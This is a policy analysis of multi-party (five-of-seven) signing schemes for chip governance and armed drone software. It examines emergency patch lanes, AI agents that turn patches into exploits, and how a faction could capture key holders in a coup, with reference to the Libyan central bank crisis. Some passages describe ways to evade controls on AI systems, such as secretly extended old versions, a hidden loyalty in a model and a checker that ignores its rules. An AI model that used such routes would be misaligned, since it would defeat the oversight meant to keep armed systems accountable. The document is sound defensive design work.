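Unanimity prevents a group of states from writing rules that throttle a rival's chips. But the approver most willing to take risks determines how quickly any new restriction is adopted, and agreement gets slower as more approvers join. The time limit forces owners to install new rules. Without it, a state could wait to install a stricter update until everyone else had, and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

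The power to extend the time limit exists because requiring unanimous approval within that limit makes blackmail possible. One approver could refuse to sign until the others met its demands, and everyone's chips would stop when time ran out. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by withholding its signature.

But extensions make another kind of cheating possible. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter version 12, and some of them also secretly sign an extension for version 11. They can keep using version 11 in a hidden data centre, where the chips have no way of knowing that version 12 exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, each with a weakness:

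- Extensions could require more signatures, but then fewer refusals are enough to stop the chips.
- Chips could prove remotely which version they are running. A cheating state could claim that the missing ones were lost in transit.
- Each approver's private key could sit inside a protected device that refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

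Chips could also refuse any extension that isn't in a transparency log, which would force the cheaters to publish it.

An expired chip could fall back to a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. This would be a permanent set of modest permissions that the approvers can't take away, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions, because the chip would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. A drone's restricted mode is simpler to build, since it mostly means switching off particular functions.

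The separation between changing and extending also works well for one state's forces, but requiring unanimity does not. The approvers of flexHEG rules are powerful states that can retaliate against a cheat. A government, however, can pressure its own key holders, and if approval must be unanimous, any one of them could then block every repair.

For the drones, any five of the seven key holders could approve a change, and any four could extend the current version. A faction with three keys could then block changes but couldn't ground the fleet. Secretly extending an old version after five holders had approved its replacement would require at least two holders to sign both, since 5 + 4 − 7 = 2. However, a faction with four keys could keep a malicious version running indefinitely.

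Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive, which protects chip owners from abusive new restrictions. People watched by police drones need protection from looser rules instead, so the designers could let five of seven key holders add a safeguard but require all seven to remove one. Somebody would still have to judge whether a complicated update removes a safeguard, because a drone can't reliably do that.

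### Emergency lanes

Operators will ask for a faster procedure when a flaw is already being exploited, and the obvious one is to accept fewer signatures. But a faction will use whichever procedure needs the fewest. Suppose the drones normally require five of seven signatures but accept two if the update is labeled "emergency", and they can't verify that the emergency is real. With a 5% risk of theft per key, the chance of a forged update rises more than 7,000-fold, from 0.0006% to 4.4%.

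A low threshold does less harm if it applies only to test machines. Foundries.io's service requires one signature for test devices and two for production devices, according to *Offline Factory TUF Keys*. This protects production devices as long as nobody can turn one into a test device by changing a setting.

Another remedy is to limit what the emergency lane can do. Two holders might be allowed to restore an earlier approved version but not to install anything new. This would have suited the CrowdStrike outage, where the latest file was faulty and the one before it worked. It helps less against a newly discovered flaw, which has often been in the software for years. It also conflicts with the counters that stop drones from reinstalling old software. The holders can resolve this by naming one permitted fallback in each release they approve, after checking that the fallback has all the current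 safeguards.

For a newly discovered flaw, it is more useful to let one or two key holders switch off the vulnerable part, such as the drones' video link, until the patch arrives. A faction could misuse this power to blind the drones at a bad moment, but not to give them new instructions.

Automatic expiry limits how long an emergency patch lasts. Three key holders might approve one for 72 hours, after which the drone returns to the previous version unless five have signed. This restrains officials who misuse the emergency process for convenience. It protects much less against a coup, since 72 hours may be all the plotters need. A malicious patch could also disable its own expiry unless the boot code enforces it.

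Notifying every holder makes secret use harder, and the transparency log can do this within seconds. The holders also need a way to respond, such as a rule that lets any three of them revoke the patch.

Later review by a court or legislature is the weakest protection against a faction trying to seize power, because a faction that wins will control the reviewers. Review still helps in ordinary times. If the police used the emergency procedure eleven times last year and only two cases were urgent, a reviewer can have its permitted uses narrowed before anyone abuses it more seriously.

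The safest emergency lane keeps all five signatures and shortens everything else.

### Patching an exploited flaw under 5 of 7

Attackers have become much faster this year. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework built to analyse security patches and produce attacks from them. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the framework watched popular web programs for updates, compared the code before and after, wrote an attack on the patched flaw and launched it automatically.

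According to CrowdStrike figures in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026), attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and the fastest attack began 35 minutes after publication. In one campaign that began on 31 August, a single operator directed a few hundred AI agents against print-management servers, using two bugs disclosed four days earlier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents took under four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first break-in. They eventually compromised 395 organisations.

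Suppose attackers are using a flaw in the drones' video link. The table gives plausible times, in hours after the police discover the attack, for a manufacturer with one signing key and for one using a 5-of-7 scheme.

| Step | One key | 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty holder switches off the video link | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The manufacturer finishes a small fix | 8 | 8 |
| Three organisations build it and compare hashes | Not required | 10 |
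| The holders' engineers read and test the change | Not required | 13 |
| Enough holders have signed | 8.5 | 16 |
| Half the drones have the fix | 20.5 | 28 |
| All the drones in service have it | 80.5 | 88 |

Threshold signing delays the patch by seven and a half hours. This delay matters, but attackers who can break in within four hours would also get in before a single-key patch. Switching off the video link in the first half hour protects the drones in both cases.

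Many organisations lose far more time after a patch is available. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. Seven and a half hours is about 0.4% of that. A compulsory three-day wait after a release appears in the log would delay the fix much more, because no drone could install it until hour 88. An emergency lane should therefore let five holders waive the wait.

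Telling seven organisations about an unpatched flaw creates its own risk. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* that in August he gave an AI agent only a rough idea of where a flaw lay, and it built a working attack in under a minute. About ten minutes after he made the fix public, strangers were probing his server for the same flaw. Schneier (2026) concludes in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a rumour of a flaw is now enough to build an attack.

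If each person who knows the details of a vulnerability has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 5% when five people at the manufacturer know. It rises to about 30% when the holders and their engineers are also told, bringing the total to 35 people. The manufacturer should therefore tell the holders to stand by without saying why, and send the details only when the fix is ready to build.

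When PHP2Shell leaked in October, attackers began trying to exploit it before a fix was available. It consisted of two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, and the fix came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. The decoy servers in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Within a week of the fix, attackers had broken into a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). Attempts were much more common than successes, though, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of break-ins at that stage.

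All these cases involve servers or programs that anyone can reach over the internet. The language model at police headquarters may run on something similar, but an attacker usually has to get near a drone or into the police network to exploit a flaw in the drone's video link. The key holders therefore have somewhat more time to sign a fix for drones than for servers.

A flaw in an AI model takes longer to repair. If the drones' face-matching model mistakes bystanders for wanted people whenever it rains, the fix is a new set of weights, which the key holders need two or three weeks to examine. In the meantime, they can switch off face matching and let officers compare the pictures themselves.

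## Testing the scheme against a faction

A faction inside a state may already employ some of the people who hold signing keys, so it may not have to steal keys one at a time. Suppose a democracy buys 500 armed patrol drones for its army and gives signing keys to seven organisations. This illustrative design includes the main protections described so far. Five of the seven holders must sign to approve software or change the list of holders. The drones refuse software that isn't in a transparency log, and their hardware locks the list of keys.

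| Key holder | Who can appoint, pay or command it |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Its directors; the defence ministry is its largest customer |
| Defence ministry | The defence minister |
| Military test agency | The head of the armed forces, and above him the minister |
| Inspector general | The head of government |
| Legislature's audit office | A majority of the legislature |
| Court-appointed officer | The supreme court |
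| Independent laboratory | A university, which depends partly on state grants |

### Counting the keys each faction can direct

| Leader of the faction | Keys from the start | More needed to approve | Can block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor executive | 1 | 4 | No |
| Military commander | 1 | 4 | No |
| Defence minister | 2 | 3 | No |
| Head of government | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The vendor executive has only one key, but his company writes the software. If he hides a secret loyalty in the model and the testers miss it, four other holders will sign in good faith. He also has an unofficial veto, because nobody else can easily write a fix if his engineers stop work. The laboratory should therefore keep a full copy of the source code, the training data and the build instructions.

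A commander at the top of the armed forces can direct the use of the test agency's key. That gives him one key, far short of the five needed, but he may not want a new version because he can already give the drones orders.

The defence minister directs the ministry and the test agency, which gives him two keys. If he threatens to cancel the vendor's contracts, he may get a third and be able to block updates. To sign an update, he would still need two of the other four keys, and the inspector general, who holds one of them, answers to the head of government, who may be the person the minister is plotting against.

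The head of government starts with three key holders: the ministry, the test agency and the inspector general. She can gain a fourth by pressuring the vendor, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. When the term of the audit office's director ends, her party's majority in the legislature picks a loyal successor, which gives her a fifth. Each step might be legal, and she could spread them over a year.

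Replacing an official helps the faction most if the key belongs to the office, because the new director then inherits the HSM and its PIN without any other holder's agreement. If each key belongs to a named person, five holders must sign a new key list before the successor can approve anything. The faction has four of those signatures, so one more holder would have to accept the appointment. Most would probably sign, because refusing would block an official whom the legislature had lawfully chosen.

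If each of the four holders outside her control had an independent 5% chance of giving in, she would get the two she needs about 1.4% of the time. Under sustained pressure, each holder's chance of giving in might be 30%, and she would succeed about 35% of the time. Once the vendor has given in, she needs only one of the other three, and her chance rises to 66%. By comparison, a thief who had to steal five keys separately had a 1 in 166,000 chance.

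A better choice of holders helps. If the opposition parties appointed the inspector general, the head of government would start with two keys and need three of the other five. With the same 30% figure, her chance of reaching the threshold falls from 35% to 16%, and she can no longer block updates alone. Raising the threshold to six instead, with the original holders, would reduce her chance to about 8%, but any two holders could then block a repair, and she would still have three keys.

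### What three keys can do by refusing

A head of government who controls three keys can't install new software, but she can keep the old software running. Suppose the laboratory discovers that the drones will accept a pursuit order from her office without a second officer's confirmation. The fix needs five signatures, and only four holders are outside her control, so she can block it. She can also stop the others from removing a stolen key from the list.

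Expiry dates help the other holders less than they might expect. Under the rule suggested earlier, four of seven can extend the current version, so she can't ground the fleet by refusing to sign. But if the other four holders want the faulty version to expire, all of them must refuse the extension, because she needs only one of them to reach four.

### Routes that need no forged approval

A faction can also leave the signing system alone and look for another way to use force. Threshold signing doesn't fully prevent any of the following.

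| Route | Effect of threshold signing |
|---|---|
| Give orders that the approved software accepts | None by itself |
| Get a court to order holders to sign | Slows it, and the log exposes the new version |
| Threaten or abduct holders | Slows it and makes it harder to hide |
| Change the law on who holds keys | Slows it if holders resist, and exposes it |
| Replace the trust anchor in each drone | Slows it and sometimes exposes it |
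| Buy drones that don't use the scheme | None |

The first route is the easiest. A commander who is entitled to send drones to guard public buildings can send 60 of them to surround the parliament. The software is working as the seven holders approved it, so no one has to sign anything. Human troops might refuse such an order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

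In Forethought's 2025 report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest two ways to limit such orders by distributing control. One is to have small groups of autonomous weapons each answer to a different junior officer, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. If each officer controlled ten drones, a plotter who wanted 100 would have to win over ten officers. The other is to let a large group act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

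They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that each should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network. The off-switch needs its own rules, because a head of government who controlled it alone could disable the drones of any unit that opposed her.

Most of these limits would be part of the drones' software. A signing threshold can't create them, but once five holders have approved them, a commander can't remove them with an update of his own. This is probably the most useful thing the scheme does against a faction.

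### Ordering a company to sign

The FBI's attempt to unlock an iPhone in 2016 shows how quickly a court can order a key holder to act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, prosecutors in Los Angeles asked for help with the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers on 16 February. That same day, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The order required Apple to disable a feature that erased the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes, and anticipated that Apple might write special software to do so.

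Apple replied nine days later. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) quotes Apple's argument that the law did not let the government "conscript and commandeer" a company. In New York, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had been considering a similar request about a different iPhone. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* records that he refused it on 29 February because he found that the same statute, the All Writs Act, did not authorize such an order. The government appealed, but it got into both phones by other means before any higher court could rule on either case.

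In the seven-holder scheme, an order against the vendor produces one signature. The head of government needs two, so she would also have to get an order against the laboratory, the audit office or the court's own officer. The laboratory is the easiest of these. The other two belong to separate branches of government, which may have legal protection from such orders, depending on the country.

Litigation also takes time. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Reply in Support of the Government’s Motion to Compel* (2016) is dated 10 March, so the two sides were still exchanging arguments 23 days after Pym's order. But Apple could afford to fight, whereas a university laboratory might give in within a week unless the scheme paid for its lawyers.

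If a court made its order secret, the remaining holders would still see the new version in the log, and the law that sets up the scheme should let them tell the legislature. Some orders to sign will be justified. A court might reasonably order a vendor to sign a repair that it was withholding to get a better price.

### Libya's central bank, August 2024

Armed groups in Libya tried to seize the country's central bank, which depended on passwords to operate. The Central Bank of Libya receives the country's oil income and pays state salaries in the territory of two rival governments. In 2024 Sadiq al-Kabir, its governor for about twelve years, fell out over spending with Abdulhamid Dbeibah, the prime minister in Tripoli.

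Gunmen besieged the headquarters of Libya's central bank in August. A week later, on the 18th, kidnappers took the bank's head of information technology from his house, according to DW's *Libya central bank halts operations over employee abduction* (2024). The bank suspended operations until his release. In *Brokering a solution to the Libyan Central Bank crisis* (2024), Winer, a former US envoy to Libya, dates the kidnapping two days earlier and says the victim had passwords for the payment systems.

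Also on 18 August, the Presidential Council, which was allied with Dbeibah, announced that it had replaced Kabir. Both chambers of the legislature rejected the decision. The United Nations (2024) reports that the council's first choice as governor declined the job, and that a committee and an acting governor entered the bank on 25 August, after Kabir had left the country. They forced their way in without a fight and found the staff gone and key operations shut down, according to Libya Security Monitor's *PC-appointed board takes over CBL HQ amid condemnations* (2024).

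An armed group called DACOT had guarded the headquarters since 2020 and had supported Kabir. A United Nations panel of experts (2024) found that DACOT allowed his removal because it had become isolated among Tripoli's armed groups and wanted to improve relations with them.

The new board controlled the building but couldn't make payments. On 27 August its deputy governor, Abdel-Fattah Ghaffar, appealed to Kabir on television to "give the people the passwords", as Bloomberg's *Libya’s Central Bank Coup Turns to Farce With Plea for Passwords* (2024) reports. An analyst in The National's *How Libya's unfolding central bank feud could escalate tension* (2024) said that only Kabir had the access code for the whole system. Winer says instead that Kabir took with him the staff who held the keys.

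| | Kabir, abroad | The new board, in Tripoli |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | No | Yes, from 25 August |
| Domestic payment systems | Yes, at first | Not at first; yes by mid-September |
| Public channels | The bank's website | The bank's verified Facebook page |
| Support in the legislature | Both chambers opposed his removal | No |
| Foreign banks | They had dealt with him for years | Most stopped dealing with the bank |

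Reuters' *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024) reports that the board asked commercial banks to pay state salaries from their own reserves, while Kabir used the website to tell the banks to ignore people "impersonating" board members. The central bank carried out no transactions for more than a week. Eastern leaders stopped oil production in protest.

The passwords delayed the new board only briefly. Libya Al-Ahrar's *New CBL board says it has restored all systems* (2024) reports the board's claim on 2 September that it was working "at full capacity". Kabir had reason to deny this, but on 12 September he confirmed the domestic part, saying in Reuters' *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024) that employees had returned and salary payments were working. He had earlier accused militias of abducting employees' relatives to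 force the employees back to work. He was a party to the dispute, but if the accusation is true, the board may have recovered the systems by pressuring the people who knew how to run them.

Foreign banks were a bigger obstacle. Kabir said that more than 30 international institutions had suspended dealings. The board had denied this, but the UN also found that the international banking system had largely halted transactions with Libya. It is less clear who could use SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, mentions one report that the new board had the SWIFT codes, while an opinion article in Euronews (2024) says that the board's governor couldn't use the system. The codes may not have mattered much, since a foreign bank could refuse a correctly coded instruction from people it didn't recognize.

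On 26 September, UN-backed talks settled on a new governor, Naji Issa, instead of Kabir or the council's choice. Oil production was back to normal by mid-October, after a partial shutdown that had cost the country about $1.4 billion.

Holding the passwords therefore gained Kabir between one and three weeks, and foreign banks' refusal to cooperate probably did more to force a settlement. The drones, by contrast, will accept five valid signatures whoever is behind them, and nobody abroad has to agree before they fly.

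Unlike Libya's new board, which needed the payment passwords to run the bank from day to day, a faction that seizes the drones can fly them on the approved software without any signing keys. The key holders could stop this only by letting the approval expire, and only if the drones themselves enforced the expiry date.

Kabir's position was also a poor model, because he or a few people loyal to him could stop the salaries of a whole country. With seven independent holders and a threshold of five, nobody could have taken over the payment systems by kidnapping one technician, and the governor couldn't have shut them down by leaving the country.

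### New laws, new chips and new drones

A government with a majority can pass a law that names new key holders, but the drones will accept the new list only if five of the existing holders sign it. If the holders comply, the change takes a few days. If they refuse, the government can prosecute them for breaking the law or send technicians to replace the trust anchors by hand. Ten technicians could convert 50 drones in two and a half days, on the earlier estimate.

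Governments will sometimes have good reasons to change the holders, such as a laboratory closing or an official turning out to be corrupt. The scheme treats these cases the same as a purge, though 30 days' public notice gives people a chance to tell them apart. Staggered terms help more, because a new government can't replace the audit director, the court's officer and the inspector general all at once if each serves six years and they leave in different years. An old decision can also make a takeover look legal, as when Libya's Presidential Council justified its appointment by citing a parliamentary vote from 2018.

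How easily a leader can drop the rule depends partly on where it is written down. Forethought's 2026 article notes that a US Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons and that the government could rescind it at any time. The article recommends putting limits into law and suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass.

Finally, the faction can buy other drones. A presidential guard with 80 new aircraft from a different supplier does not need the army's 500. The legislature can refuse to pay for armed drones outside the scheme, and its audit office can look for them in the accounts, but both are controls on spending. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also extend oversight to factories that could quickly switch from making general-purpose robots to making military ones, whatever their stated purpose.

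### Signing the rules instead of the model

One proposal would make it easier for key holders to understand what they are approving. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, separate program that sits between an AI system and the machine it controls. The AI can't reach the motors or brakes directly, so it sends each command to this program, which checks it against a list of signed rules and then passes it on, changes it to something permitted or blocks it. If a car's AI asks for a sharper turn than is safe at the current speed, the program reduces the angle to the maximum allowed.

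Experts would write the rules in something close to ordinary language. For extra security, M of N authorized people would have to sign them, a requirement that Wang and colleagues compare to a parliamentary majority vote. A key holder can read a rule such as "do not release a weapon inside the national border" in a few seconds, but checking a new set of weights takes weeks and may still miss a hidden loyalty.

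Keeping the rules in a separate file also makes a stricter threshold practical. Software updates could require five of seven signatures, and changes to the rules could require all seven. The head of government would then need the other four holders to sign before she could remove the border rule. If each is 30% likely to sign, her chance of removing it drops from 35% to less than 1%.

The design has gaps when the opponent is a faction. Wang and colleagues want to contain a hostile AI, so they assume that nobody attacks the hardware, but an army owns its drones and employs people who can open them. They also assume that people can write a sufficient set of rules. People could plausibly do this for steering angles, but a rule against helping a coup is much harder to write, because surrounding a parliament looks much like guarding it. The M-of-N suggestion covers only the rules, and a separate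 key signs the checking program. Whoever held that key could install a checker that ignored the rules, so the checker would need the same threshold. A simple majority would also be a poor choice of M, since a governing party often has one.

### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

A determined head of government could eventually defeat most of this scheme. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they give several reasons to build them anyway.

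Some safeguards are hard for one person to remove because other powerful people would lose something and resist. In the seven-holder scheme, the legislature and the courts would each lose a key. Safeguards that cause little disruption are also harder to attack, because a leader needs an excuse to abolish a check, and a month's delay to every repair is a much better excuse than a delay of seven hours.

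Another argument for the scheme is that many people who might seize power are opportunists. They wouldn't spend a year replacing auditors, but might act if they found themselves in sole control of an army's software during a crisis. Removing easy opportunities might therefore prevent most attempts. This seems plausible, but it depends on how many plotters are opportunists, which is hard to measure. The scheme does less against a patient leader with a majority in the legislature.

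Their last reason is that nobody knows who will be in power later. A governing party that expects to lose an election someday has an interest in keeping its successor from controlling the drones alone. The best time to adopt such a scheme is therefore well before a crisis, while both main parties can still imagine being in opposition.

### Objections from the armed forces

Soldiers would have reasonable objections to the scheme, starting with its speed. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, an army that takes three weeks to approve a new model will always be behind. The scheme delays only software changes, not orders, and for a small fix the extra delay was about seven and a half hours. But new models are what an army would want most in a war fought with AI. The holders could approve a range of radio settings in advance and let commanders choose within it, but they can't approve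 a model that doesn't exist yet.

Secrecy is the next difficulty. Seven organisations would know about each weakness in the drones and each planned improvement, so foreign spies would have seven places to look. But civilian bodies can handle secrets. The United States has a special court that hears secret requests for surveillance, and Forethought's 2026 article suggests that such courts or congressional committees could receive automatic warnings of suspicious AI behaviour. It also calls for the congressional audit office to have more capacity to examine AI used in national security. An enemy could also attack the holders directly. Destroying three offices in the capital would stop all updates, so each holder needs a deputy with a backup key in another city.

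A more fundamental objection is that the scheme conflicts with unity of command. Armed forces try to give each operation one commander, who has the authority to win it and takes the blame for losing. A laboratory that refuses to sign an update takes no such responsibility. Supporters can reply that the key holders approve equipment and don't direct operations, much as a legislature decides which weapons to buy without choosing targets. That reply works for a radio but less well for an AI model that decides which orders to carry out, because approving the model partly determines what the commander can do.

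A related concern is that three unelected holders (the vendor, the laboratory and the court's officer) could together block a lawful change that an elected government wanted. Five holders could also approve an update over the objections of both the ministry and the test agency. The army can protect itself from unwanted updates by running the server that decides which drones receive them. Under Uptane, that server is the director, which the manufacturer normally runs but a fleet owner can run instead. Any veto carries the risk of blocking a lawful change, but requiring holders to publish their reasons for refusing, or to give them to the legislature if they are secret, would make the veto harder to abuse.

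Forethought's 2026 article calls for developing multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons, along with geographic limits and a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command. It also acknowledges these costs, noting that some rules may slow adoption and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It favors safeguards that don't significantly weaken a country's capabilities. The article lists ideas without working out a design, so it doesn't specify how many approvals would be too many.

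Drones that patrol the capital pose the greatest danger of a coup, and delaying a new model for them by a few weeks usually does little harm. When drones are fighting abroad, a delay can lead to deaths, but they are less useful to a plotter because they are far from the capital. An army could therefore require five of seven signatures for software that runs at home and three for software that runs only abroad. The boot code would have to refuse to run the three-signature software inside the border, which is difficult when an attacker can fake the drone's position. The army should reinstall the five-signature software on drones coming back from a war before they fly again, and the legislature's auditors could check this at the depot.
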